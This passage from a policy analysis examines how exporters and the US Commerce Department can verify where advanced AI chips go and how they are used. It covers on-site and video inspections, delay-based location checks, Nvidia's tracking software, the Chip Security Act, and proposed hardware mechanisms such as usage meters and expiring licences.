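BIS runs post-delivery checks separately from those for weapons. It has reported more than a thousand checks a year in recent years, covering goods from machine tools to aircraft parts as well as chips. These totals do not show how often officials check AI chips or what they find. BIS keeps only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered South-East Asia and Australia. Gerut reports that Congress has approved $44 million more for BIS's work against illicit exports,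 including funding for new officers for Taiwan and Finland. The administration has asked for 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce.

Two checks on AI chips have become public in some detail, and neither is encouraging. Megaspeed voluntarily allowed US agents to visit in June 2025, and the US government has not published what they found. The company was not blacklisted until 17 months later, and it has cited its cooperation with inspections in its defence.

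The Supermicro indictment describes the other check. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of the real ones. They showed some to an auditor from the manufacturer in August 2025 and later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The real servers were allegedly already in China.

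The 45% chance of an inspector noticing 60 missing chips in the example data centre assumes that each missing chip leaves a gap. If a convincing dummy fills each gap and the inspector recognises one dummy in ten, the chance falls to about 6%. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would restore most of the lost chance, but it would annoy an honest operator.

Inspections can also come too late. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in April and May, and the manufacturer's audit took place in August, when even a perfect inspection could only have discovered the loss. A supplier can limit how much it loses to a single buyer by sending chips in several batches and inspecting each batch before releasing the next.

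### China's promise to allow visits

In 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on terms for American officials to visit Chinese companies and check how they were using controlled goods. The Chinese ministry had to arrange each visit, and its officials accompanied the Americans.

The arrangement gave China control of the timetable, and the visits fell badly behind, though China could attribute part of the delay to the pandemic. In February 2022 BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List, which names parties whose honesty it has been unable to confirm. Companies on the list lose licence exceptions, and for goods that need no licence they must give the exporter a signed statement about end use, which is another promise.

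BIS adopted a stricter policy on blocked checks on 7 October 2022, the day it announced its first broad controls on AI chips. If a foreign government prevents a check on a company for 60 days after the request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check because of the government, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. China started allowing visits again within weeks. BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the Unverified List that December after completing checks, and another 27 in August 2023. Russia kept blocking checks, and BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List.

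The simple model of the recipient's choice helps explain why the policy worked on China. A supplier may never discover a secret diversion, but it knows at once when a government has refused a visit. Because the probability of detecting a refusal is close to 1, a moderate penalty is enough if the supplier actually imposes it. The fixed deadlines made the penalty believable, because officials no longer had to decide each time whether a delay justified a quarrel. Russia had little more to lose from a penalty because it was already under heavy sanctions.

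The evidence is inconclusive. The visits resumed at about the time China was preparing to relax its pandemic restrictions, and Chinese companies were anxious about the new chip controls for other reasons. The penalty also fell on the companies, although their government was causing the delay. Penalizing them presumably worked because Beijing wanted them to keep their American suppliers. It would work less well for a company that Beijing was glad to see switch to Chinese suppliers.

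A restored right to visit also has limits, because up to 120 days can pass before a blocked check leads to the harsher step. That is ample time to bring back equipment or prepare dummies. The delay has mattered more since January 2026, when BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China. BIS still needs China's cooperation to inspect how a Chinese data centre uses its chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

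A Chinese company can get computing power by renting chips abroad, without owning them or bringing them into China. Until November 2026, this was usually legal. Mike Lawler, a New York congressman, introduced a bill to change this in 2025, arguing that physical export controls did not cover this kind of access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but BIS acted first with its own rule on remote access.

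Megaspeed's Chinese customers are one example of the practice, and the Wall Street Journal described another in November 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre through an Indonesian telecommunications company that had bought the servers. Indonesia could have promised that the chips would stay in the country and kept that promise while INF Tech used them. The 2,300 chips would be at least three times the amount that a data centre may provide to such customers under the November rule before its supplier needs a licence.

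In June 2025 the same newspaper reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held about 4.8 million gigabytes of data for training AI models. The engineers used some 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the results home. A firm that works this way sends little data over the network during training, so a host government monitoring internet traffic for unusual transfers might see nothing. The server operator's contracts and customer records would be better evidence, provided the customer had given its real name.

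Unlike smuggling, renting was legal. It also let the customer pay only for what it used, and the chips stayed where Nvidia would maintain them. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called diversion "a recipe for failure". The company has an interest in saying so, but large clusters do break down often, and a buyer without spare parts would struggle to keep one running.

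Under the November rule, a Chinese developer that could previously rent several thousand chips in one place must now find a licensed operator or evade the rule. This will make smuggled chips more attractive to some developers. If seizures rise in 2027, the cause may be stricter rules on renting rather than a decline in the honesty of host governments.

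## Checking where AI chips are

The location of the chips is the easiest to check of the four claims an assurance can cover. A supplier can send inspectors to the data centre, direct a video tour from its own offices, or measure how quickly the chips respond to a message. The table compares these methods, mainly using Avellar and Grunewald's ratings and cost estimates.

| | On-site inspection | Directed video inspection | Delay-based check |
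|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, because staff must travel | Lower, mostly staff time | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| Accuracy | The exact rack, on the day of the visit | The exact rack, if the video is genuine | An area tens to hundreds of kilometres across |
| Intrusion | High | Moderate | Low |
| Readiness | In use | The equipment exists, and other fields use similar methods | Prototypes and early commercial use |

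An operator with enough money and control over the building, the chips and the network might defeat any of these methods, so a clean result is some evidence of where the chips are but doesn't prove it.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at a site before they can tell whether any are missing, and BIS often lacks one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its licence and shipping records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many should be on site today. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for BIS, but a group of specially approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An assurance could close this gap if the host government promised to make every large data centre do the same.

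With a list in hand, inspectors do not have to look at all 10,000 chips. Suppose 1% of them, or 100, are missing. A position chosen at random then has a 99% chance of being in order, and the chance that n positions are all in order is about 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, that figure has to fall to 5%:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

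So the inspectors need to check about 300 chips. (The exact answer is 294, because they never check the same position twice.) At two minutes a chip, that is ten hours' work for one person. Smaller losses take much more work to find:

| Chips missing from 10,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 60 | 486 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

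The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site if the share of missing chips stays the same. A data centre with 1% of its 100,000 chips missing also needs about 300 checks, so large sites need fewer checks per chip.

The inspectors have to spread their checks around the building, because a thief is likely to take whole servers, each with eight chips. If the inspectors save time by opening 38 servers and reading all eight serial numbers in each, they will have checked 304 chips, but their chance of finding a gap is only about 32%, because once they have seen one chip in a server, checking the other seven adds very little information.

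The figure of 300 also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If the operator has put dummies in place of the missing chips, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, and inspectors recognise one dummy in ten, they need about 3,000 checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. They also suggest a stronger check, in which a running chip proves its identity cryptographically. A dummy cannot do this, so the number would fall back to about 300.

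### Directed video inspection

In a directed video inspection, the auditor works remotely and an employee of the data centre carries the camera. The company first sends its inventory and a floor plan. During the call, the auditor chooses where the employee goes, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor also asks for things nobody could have filmed beforehand, such as the employee holding up a code the auditor has just read out. The camera should sign its footage with the time and place of recording.

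The same sampling arithmetic applies, so checking 300 chips by video call would take a very long time. The method is better suited to following up a specific doubt, such as 20 chips that have stopped responding to messages. It also suits a host government that objects to American officials on its soil but could accept an inspection by video.

Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is more critical. It judged five kinds of location check by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and delay-based checks currently meet all four criteria, and that the others, including video, are not secure enough.

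### Asking for chips back

An exporter can also check chips without sending an inspector, by picking serial numbers at random and giving the operator 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. A chip already in China is unlikely to arrive in time.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this idea as highly effective and think it would be a small burden, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. A study of 1,056 chips at an American computing centre found that about 0.45% were replaced each year, which would mean 45 a year at the example data centre. But recalling 45 chips at random gives only a 36% chance of including at least one of 100 missing chips. Recalling 300 would raise that chance but require nearly seven times the normal number of replacements, so the exporter can't get a high chance of detection at a single site without a heavier burden. CSET also disagrees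 about how well the method works, because it found that posting chips to an inspector is not secure enough.

### How the delay method works

The delay method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in four steps.

1. When the manufacturer makes a chip, it gives the chip a secret key that no other chip has. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce one.
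2. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock, confirms the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it was. Because the signal has to go there and back, the formula is

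greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the greatest distance is

200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 400 km.

Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second. A supplier that wants a distance limit that holds for any network would use that speed, which gives 600 km.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the network equipment and the chip add delays. Suppose the chip is 100 km away but the cable to it is 160 km long. The signal then spends 1.6 milliseconds in the cable on the round trip. If network equipment adds 0.4 milliseconds and the chip takes 1 millisecond to sign, the total is 3 milliseconds and the limit is 300 km, three times the real distance. If the shortest signing time for this type of chip is known, the server can subtract it,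 which cuts the limit to 200 km. It can't safely subtract the detour, because the signal's route is unknown.

All these delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from either a distant chip or a nearby chip on a congested network.

This makes the method good at ruling out distant places. No part of China is within 2,000 km of Abu Dhabi, so a chip in China would take at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi over fibre. If all 10,000 chips answer within 4 milliseconds, none of them is in China, though the supplier cannot tell which building in the Emirates they are in.

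The method is much weaker near a border. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is about 20 km from the centre of Singapore, so a promise that chips will stay in Malaysia would be hard to check by timing alone. That may not matter to a supplier concerned only about China. But if the assurance names a country or a particular site, the supplier needs another method to confirm it.

Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Each server places the chip within a circle around itself, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. A server close to the data centre helps most, because it gives the smallest circle. The host government could allow one on its territory, and a supplier could write that permission into the assurance.

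Satellite navigation would be far more precise than the delay method, but its signals are weak inside buildings. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that proposed the delay method for export controls, also describes satellite positions as easier to falsify.

### Tests and prototypes

The most detailed published figures come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tested location checks on rented AI chips. Customers cannot always access a rented chip's built-in key, so the researchers identified each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware and timed its replies to servers at known places. They could place a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, within 79 km, but an older V100 only within 298 km. At fibre speed, those limits correspond to round trips of about 0.8 and 3 milliseconds. The V100's limit was larger because the nearest trusted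 server was further away, not because of the chip's age.

These are limits on where the chip could be, not measured errors, and two chips are a small sample. The test also relied on the host's cooperation, since an operator can always switch a chip off or refuse to run the software. Still, the test suggests that a supplier could locate chips more accurately by adding servers, without waiting for new chips.

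Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check using the delay method also works on Nvidia's H100, but they give no accuracy figure. CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but not always Johor from Singapore.

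Estimates of how soon the method could be ready differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think about one year is enough, because the chips already have keys and need only new software. Events since then favour the shorter estimate for a basic version. The longer estimate may still be right for the more secure version that an agreement between rival powers would need.

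CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. This is because sending another message to a chip costs almost nothing, while another visit costs an air fare. The highest estimate for running the servers is $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, that would cost the supplier $125 per chip each year, less than half a percent of a $28,000 purchase price. CSET still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

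The server can query all 10,000 chips every day, so it does not need to sample. Many chips will fail to respond for innocent reasons. If 150 are switched off for repairs on a typical day, another 100 that have left the country could go unnoticed for a while. The supplier can identify the chips that haven't responded for weeks, then ask to see them on video or send someone to look.

The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips respond only when they are running and connected. This gap is serious because the Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China may never have been switched on at the declared site. A deadline for the first response would help. If 500 chips left the factory in March and none has responded by June, the exporter has a reason to investigate, even without knowing where they are.

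### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already checks where chips are. It combines the delay method with data that servers report about themselves, and it covers more than 100,000 chips in data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That would be enough chips for ten data centres like the example, but fewer than the middle estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

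Installing the software was optional at first. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to be official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia then announced, on 30 November, that it would require the free software at all "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. Nvidia has not announced a start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is also appointing a head of compliance, who will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

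The software is no longer optional for neoclouds abroad, but the requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, not a law, so Nvidia could drop it as easily as it adopted it. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before senators questioned Huang about smuggling. The announcement does not cover other kinds of buyer, such as a state-owned research centre or a manufacturer with its own servers.

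The results would be independent of the operator and the host government, so a supplier government could use them to check both parties' promises. But they would depend on Nvidia, which earns money from the customers it would be reporting on. The software can track chips for US government audits, and those audits would be more useful if BIS could send its own challenges to a few thousand chips and compare the answers with Nvidia's.

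### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted the chips illegally.

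The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The options include site inspections, delay-based checks and attestations by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's attestation here is a written statement, not the cryptographic kind that a chip produces. If Commerce accepted only written statements, it would be collecting more promises about where chips are instead of verifying their location, as the law intends.

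Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, has a good objection to the wording on inspections. The text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for each one. Commerce could fix this in its own rules without waiting for Congress to change the Act.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for Nvidia. Smaller chip makers without a network of servers may have a stronger argument.

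Critics also fear that chips that report their location could lead to chips that their makers can disable remotely. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or any function that stops a chip from working outside a set area. The delay method needs neither, since it alerts the supplier that a chip is in the wrong place and people decide how to respond.

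By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and negotiators were working on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the measures needed. Both chambers still have to vote on the final text, and the president has to sign it.

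Two other measures would go into the defence bill with the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips over a network. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that using the defence bill in this way is preventing proper debate of the Chip Security Act. This criticism is fair because the Act would leave so much to the Commerce Department.

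If the Act passes in December 2026 with the March wording, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. It covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so chips already in a data centre would apparently be exempt until someone re-exported or transferred them. If the example data centre received its 10,000 chips this year, the exporter would have to rely on whatever checks it had negotiated with the host government.

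### Easier export terms for chips that report their location

Another approach is to reward chip companies for adding location features instead of requiring them to. Under conditional export controls, chips that can show where they are face lighter restrictions, which would give companies a reason to add these features. The think tank IFP argues that they have had little reason to do so, because they profit indirectly when smugglers buy their products.

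The diffusion rule of January 2025 contained an early example. To become a National Validated End User, a company had to be able to verify that its chips had not left the country of destination. BIS named the delay method as one way to do this, but it abandoned the rule before anyone could see how well this worked.

Tao Burga of IFP proposed a fuller version in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The proposal would have changed the diffusion rule's exception for small buyers, which allowed each company about 1,700 chips a year. In countries where diversion was a particular concern, such as Malaysia and Singapore, Burga would have cut the limit to 200 chips but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

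The exception attracted smugglers because they can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. With a limit of 1,700 chips per company, six shell companies could have imported 10,000 chips. A limit of 200 would have required 50 companies, and that many new companies ordering the same chips might have attracted attention. If the chips had been certified, six companies would still have been enough, but BIS could have noticed when the chips left.

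To earn the certificate, a chip had to resist tampering. It also had to either let BIS check easily and regularly, for example every month, that it was not in a forbidden place, or become much less useful if it was in one. Burga's draft prioritizes avoiding errors in which a smuggled chip appears to be where it should be. The delay method suits that priority because ordinary network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, which leads to false alarms instead.

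Burga argues that his proposal carries little risk because it only tightens the rules for chips without the features, so the United States would be no worse off if the features proved useless. This is true of his proposal, but not of every conditional control. The withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 would have exempted small, monitored installations from licensing. If the monitoring had failed, officials would also have lost the chance to review the sale. Burga would not use such terms for sales to China or Russia, whose governments have the means to defeat the features.

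The Chip Security Act would make this idea partly redundant, because a supplier cannot offer easier terms for having a means of checking location if every exported chip must have one. It could still offer them for a better means, such as delay checks instead of a company's written statement. It could also offer a larger allocation to a host government that allows trusted servers near its data centres and requires operators to keep their chips connected than to one that only promises the chips will not be moved.

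## Checking and limiting what AI chips are used for

A supplier can confirm that all 10,000 chips are in Abu Dhabi without knowing what they are computing. Engineers have proposed several features that would report or restrict how chips are used. Most do not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined operator's attempts to bypass them. Some would let a foreign government switch the chips off, so a recipient has reason to ask for assurances in return before accepting them.

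### Why a chip's work does not reveal its purpose

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans, while an intelligence agency trains one to find missile launchers in satellite photographs. Both could use the same published design and software, on the same number of chips, for the same number of days. Only the pictures and their labels would differ, and neither would want to show those to a foreign inspector.

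Even a model's training data may not show whether the model will be put to military use. A company could train a general language model on ordinary text and sell it to an army a year later. An inspector who had watched every calculation during training would have found no military purpose, because there was none yet.

An agreement on end use has to limit something measurable, such as the amount of computing or the size of a cluster, instead of the purpose itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that proving compliance with a technical rule is not enough, because someone must also show that the rule addresses the concern behind it. For example, a ban on military use might become a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could in principle check that, but a military model that reads satellite photographs would probably need much less computing, so the rule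 would allow it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close twenty mechanisms are to being usable. The last column of the table largely follows those ratings.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Who needs to be trusted | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | Counts of operations, clock cycles or energy | A signed total | The chip maker | Counters exist, but no tamper-resistant prototype |
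| Attestation of software and workloads | Fingerprints of programs, data or saved models | A signed statement of what ran | The chip maker | On sale for ordinary cloud security; not ready for hostile operators |
| Cluster limits | Chip identities and connections | Refusal of extra connections | The chip maker and whoever can raise the limit | Proposed |
| Expiring licences | A signed licence and a usage count | Slowdown or shutdown when the licence runs out | Whoever signs the licences | Proposed for AI chips; a similar commercial product exists |
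| Flexible guarantees | All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip | Verified claims, or automatic enforcement of a rule | The makers of an added processor and whoever sets its rules | Proposed |
| Cloud customer checks | Identity, ownership and declared use | A decision to accept or refuse a customer | The cloud company | Simple for one company, harder across many |

### Metering

AI chips already record much of their own activity. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters for operations, memory access and power use, but Ansari considers them weak evidence because they were designed for debugging and firmware can alter them. A meter for export control would have to store its count where the operator could not change it and sign the total with the chip's secret key.

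The total would limit what the data centre could have trained. At full speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If they average 40% of that, they reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, in

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A month's total well below 10²⁵ would rule out a training run of that size in that month, but a total above it would not prove that one took place, because a thousand small jobs can add up to the same figure.

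The circuits would take up little space. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip would carry 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is the bigger obstacle. By one estimate, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips already in circulation will stay in use, outside any such scheme, for much of that time. The 10,000 chips in the example would probably be obsolete before most of the world's chips had trustworthy meters.

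### Attestation of software and workloads

Attestation can show which program a chip ran, not just how much work it did. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the hash, and the exporter compares it with the hashes of approved programs. Nvidia's H100 already offers a version of this for cloud customers who want to protect their data from the data centre's operator.

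Stopping a government from cheating is harder than keeping out a thief when the government owns the building and can take the chips apart. Researchers have also broken into the protected areas of ordinary processors several times. A large training run uses thousands of AI chips, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the protection on these chips did not yet cover work spread over several of them, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

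The hospital and the intelligence agency could also run the same approved program. The exporter could tell them apart only if the attestation covered the data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that customers could prove they had avoided a particular dataset without revealing the one they used. That would work for a known collection of military images, but the exporter would have to name the forbidden data in advance.

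A developer could instead save copies of its model at intervals during training and give the exporter their hashes. Inspectors would rerun some intervals, chosen at random, on a cluster that both sides trust and check whether the results matched. They would not need to rerun much, because if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Researchers have not yet produced a version that is both efficient and provably secure, and Ansari rates the idea as needing further research.

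### Recognising training by its physical traces

Training a model and running a finished one draw power in different patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads on nine chip models and built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised workloads that were hardest to classify.

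Even the higher figure would produce many false alarms at a large site. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips are secretly training a model and the other 9,900 are doing permitted work. In the main test the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, so one check of every chip would give

100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 correct alarms and 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 false ones.

About three in four alarms would be false. Repeated checks would help, unless some honest customers' work resembles training. The method also requires hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings, which Rahman and Tajdari assumed but did not build.

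In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip. The verifier would own the probe, so the operator's software could not alter its readings. Kimpson first recorded the chip doing the work its operator had declared, then looked for departures from that pattern. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among the work of a finished model, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, but a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

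The probe could work with chips already in use, which is a major advantage over a new meter. But if the first recording is incomplete or the operator has corrupted it, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing a fault. Work missing from the recording also tends to set off alarms, so the method suits a site that runs one chatbot all day better than one whose customers start new jobs every hour. Even a perfect monitor of this kind could only detect that somebody was training a model, not whether the model was meant to find tumours or missile launchers.

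### Limits on linking chips

Some proposals would restrict what chips can do rather than report what they are doing. The largest models need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a supplier could sell chips that cannot be linked into large groups. In a "fixed set", each chip communicates at high speed only with the others in its pod. With an "adjustable cap", chips identify one another cryptographically and reject connections above a limit that a regulator can raise. BIS once asked for comments on limiting chips to less than one gigabyte a second when they communicate outside an approved pod. The withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 would have relied on software to prevent small installations from being linked together.

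No existing AI chip has such a limit built in. A fixed set would also complicate repairs. If 45 of the 10,000 chips fail each year, someone must authorise 45 replacements to join existing pods. A more serious problem is that developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds.

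A cap on cluster size does not prevent uses that need few chips. An army could run a trained model for reading satellite photographs on a single pod. Cluster limits are therefore a reasonable safeguard if a supplier fears that the recipient will train a very large model, but a poor one if it fears military use.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence allows one named chip to do a set amount of work. The issuer signs the licence digitally, and the chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops at zero unless the owner loads a new licence. In one version, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, but its customers have much less reason to try to break the licensing than a government under export controls would.

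Developers disagree about how soon AI chips could have built-in features that check or limit their use. Tao Burga's draft rule, published by rebuilding.tech, would have let chips with such features qualify for easier export terms starting ten months after publication. Ansari judges that off-switches built into the hardware still need research and development. That assessment seems safer to rely on when a state operates the chips.

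A licence limits how much a recipient can gain from misuse before the supplier can act, though it doesn't reveal the misuse. Suppose a government plans to misuse the data centre for two years, the exporter finds out after six months, and each licence lasts three months. If the exporter then stops renewing, the misuse ends within nine months of starting, and the government gets at most 9/24, or 37.5%, of the computing it wanted. Without licences, it could continue until the chips wore out.

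### Flexible guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could confirm that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

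This proposal comes closer than the other hardware proposals to controlling end use. The guarantee processor could encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved devices, such as those in known civilian data centres. That would prevent a customer from carrying the model on a disk to an army base and running it there, though a soldier could still use it through a civilian account.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may be less secure and support simpler rules. The flexibility of the rules is a problem for the recipient. The guarantee processor could require new firmware every three months and block the chip without it, so a government that accepted a limit on training in 2028 could face a much wider restriction on the same hardware in 2030. The parties can give control of the rules to anyone from the chip's owner to a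 group of states, and this choice may matter more to the recipient than any engineering detail.

### Checks on cloud customers

The main way to find out who is using chips remotely is for cloud companies to ask customers for identity documents, the names of their real owners and a description of their work, much as banks do. This requires no special hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip exporters compare a customer's description with company records and other public information, and note that cloud companies could do the same. For example, if a firm that sells restaurant equipment wants 4,000 chips for a month, the cloud company should ask why it needs them.

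The provider can also count chip-hours for billing and set a warning level without looking at anyone's code. Four thousand chips running for 30 days come to

4,000 × 24 × 30 = 2.88 million chip-hours.

A customer can stay below the warning level by dividing its work among several providers, or apply in another country if it is refused service in one. Providers would have to share information to notice this, which commercial rivals rarely want to do. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed agreements, of which only two include customer checks and five include limits on data transfer between chips. Those priorities are strange for an exporter worried about particular users, because customer checks could start much sooner than the limits.

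Customer checks also give the most direct evidence of purpose, since a contract or a known buyer can reveal what a power reading can't. They fail when a customer has a genuine business and an undisclosed second client. The customer's own staff are the people most likely to know about that client. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A host government could promise to protect employees who report a breach, which would require nothing from the exporter.

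### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely, and that it also mentioned calls in Congress for tracking on exported chips. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks earlier.

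Claims by unnamed experts are weak evidence that a particular chip has a backdoor. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and doubts about the H20 served that aim. But the regulator was right that American politicians wanted such features, and it could not expect Nvidia's sales material to disclose a secret one. TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator based the summons on three Chinese laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

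Nvidia denied the allegation at once and followed with a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while preserving government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's built-in access damaged users' trust.

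The Clipper Chip is a good argument against any single key that opens or stops every chip, because whoever steals the key has the same power as the government. It is a weaker argument against a licence that the buyer knows about and has agreed to. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it would rather sell chips without restrictions. Its statement defended optional software "with the user's knowledge and consent". Nvidia plans to make location software compulsory for newer cloud companies abroad, which will know about the software but cannot freely refuse it.

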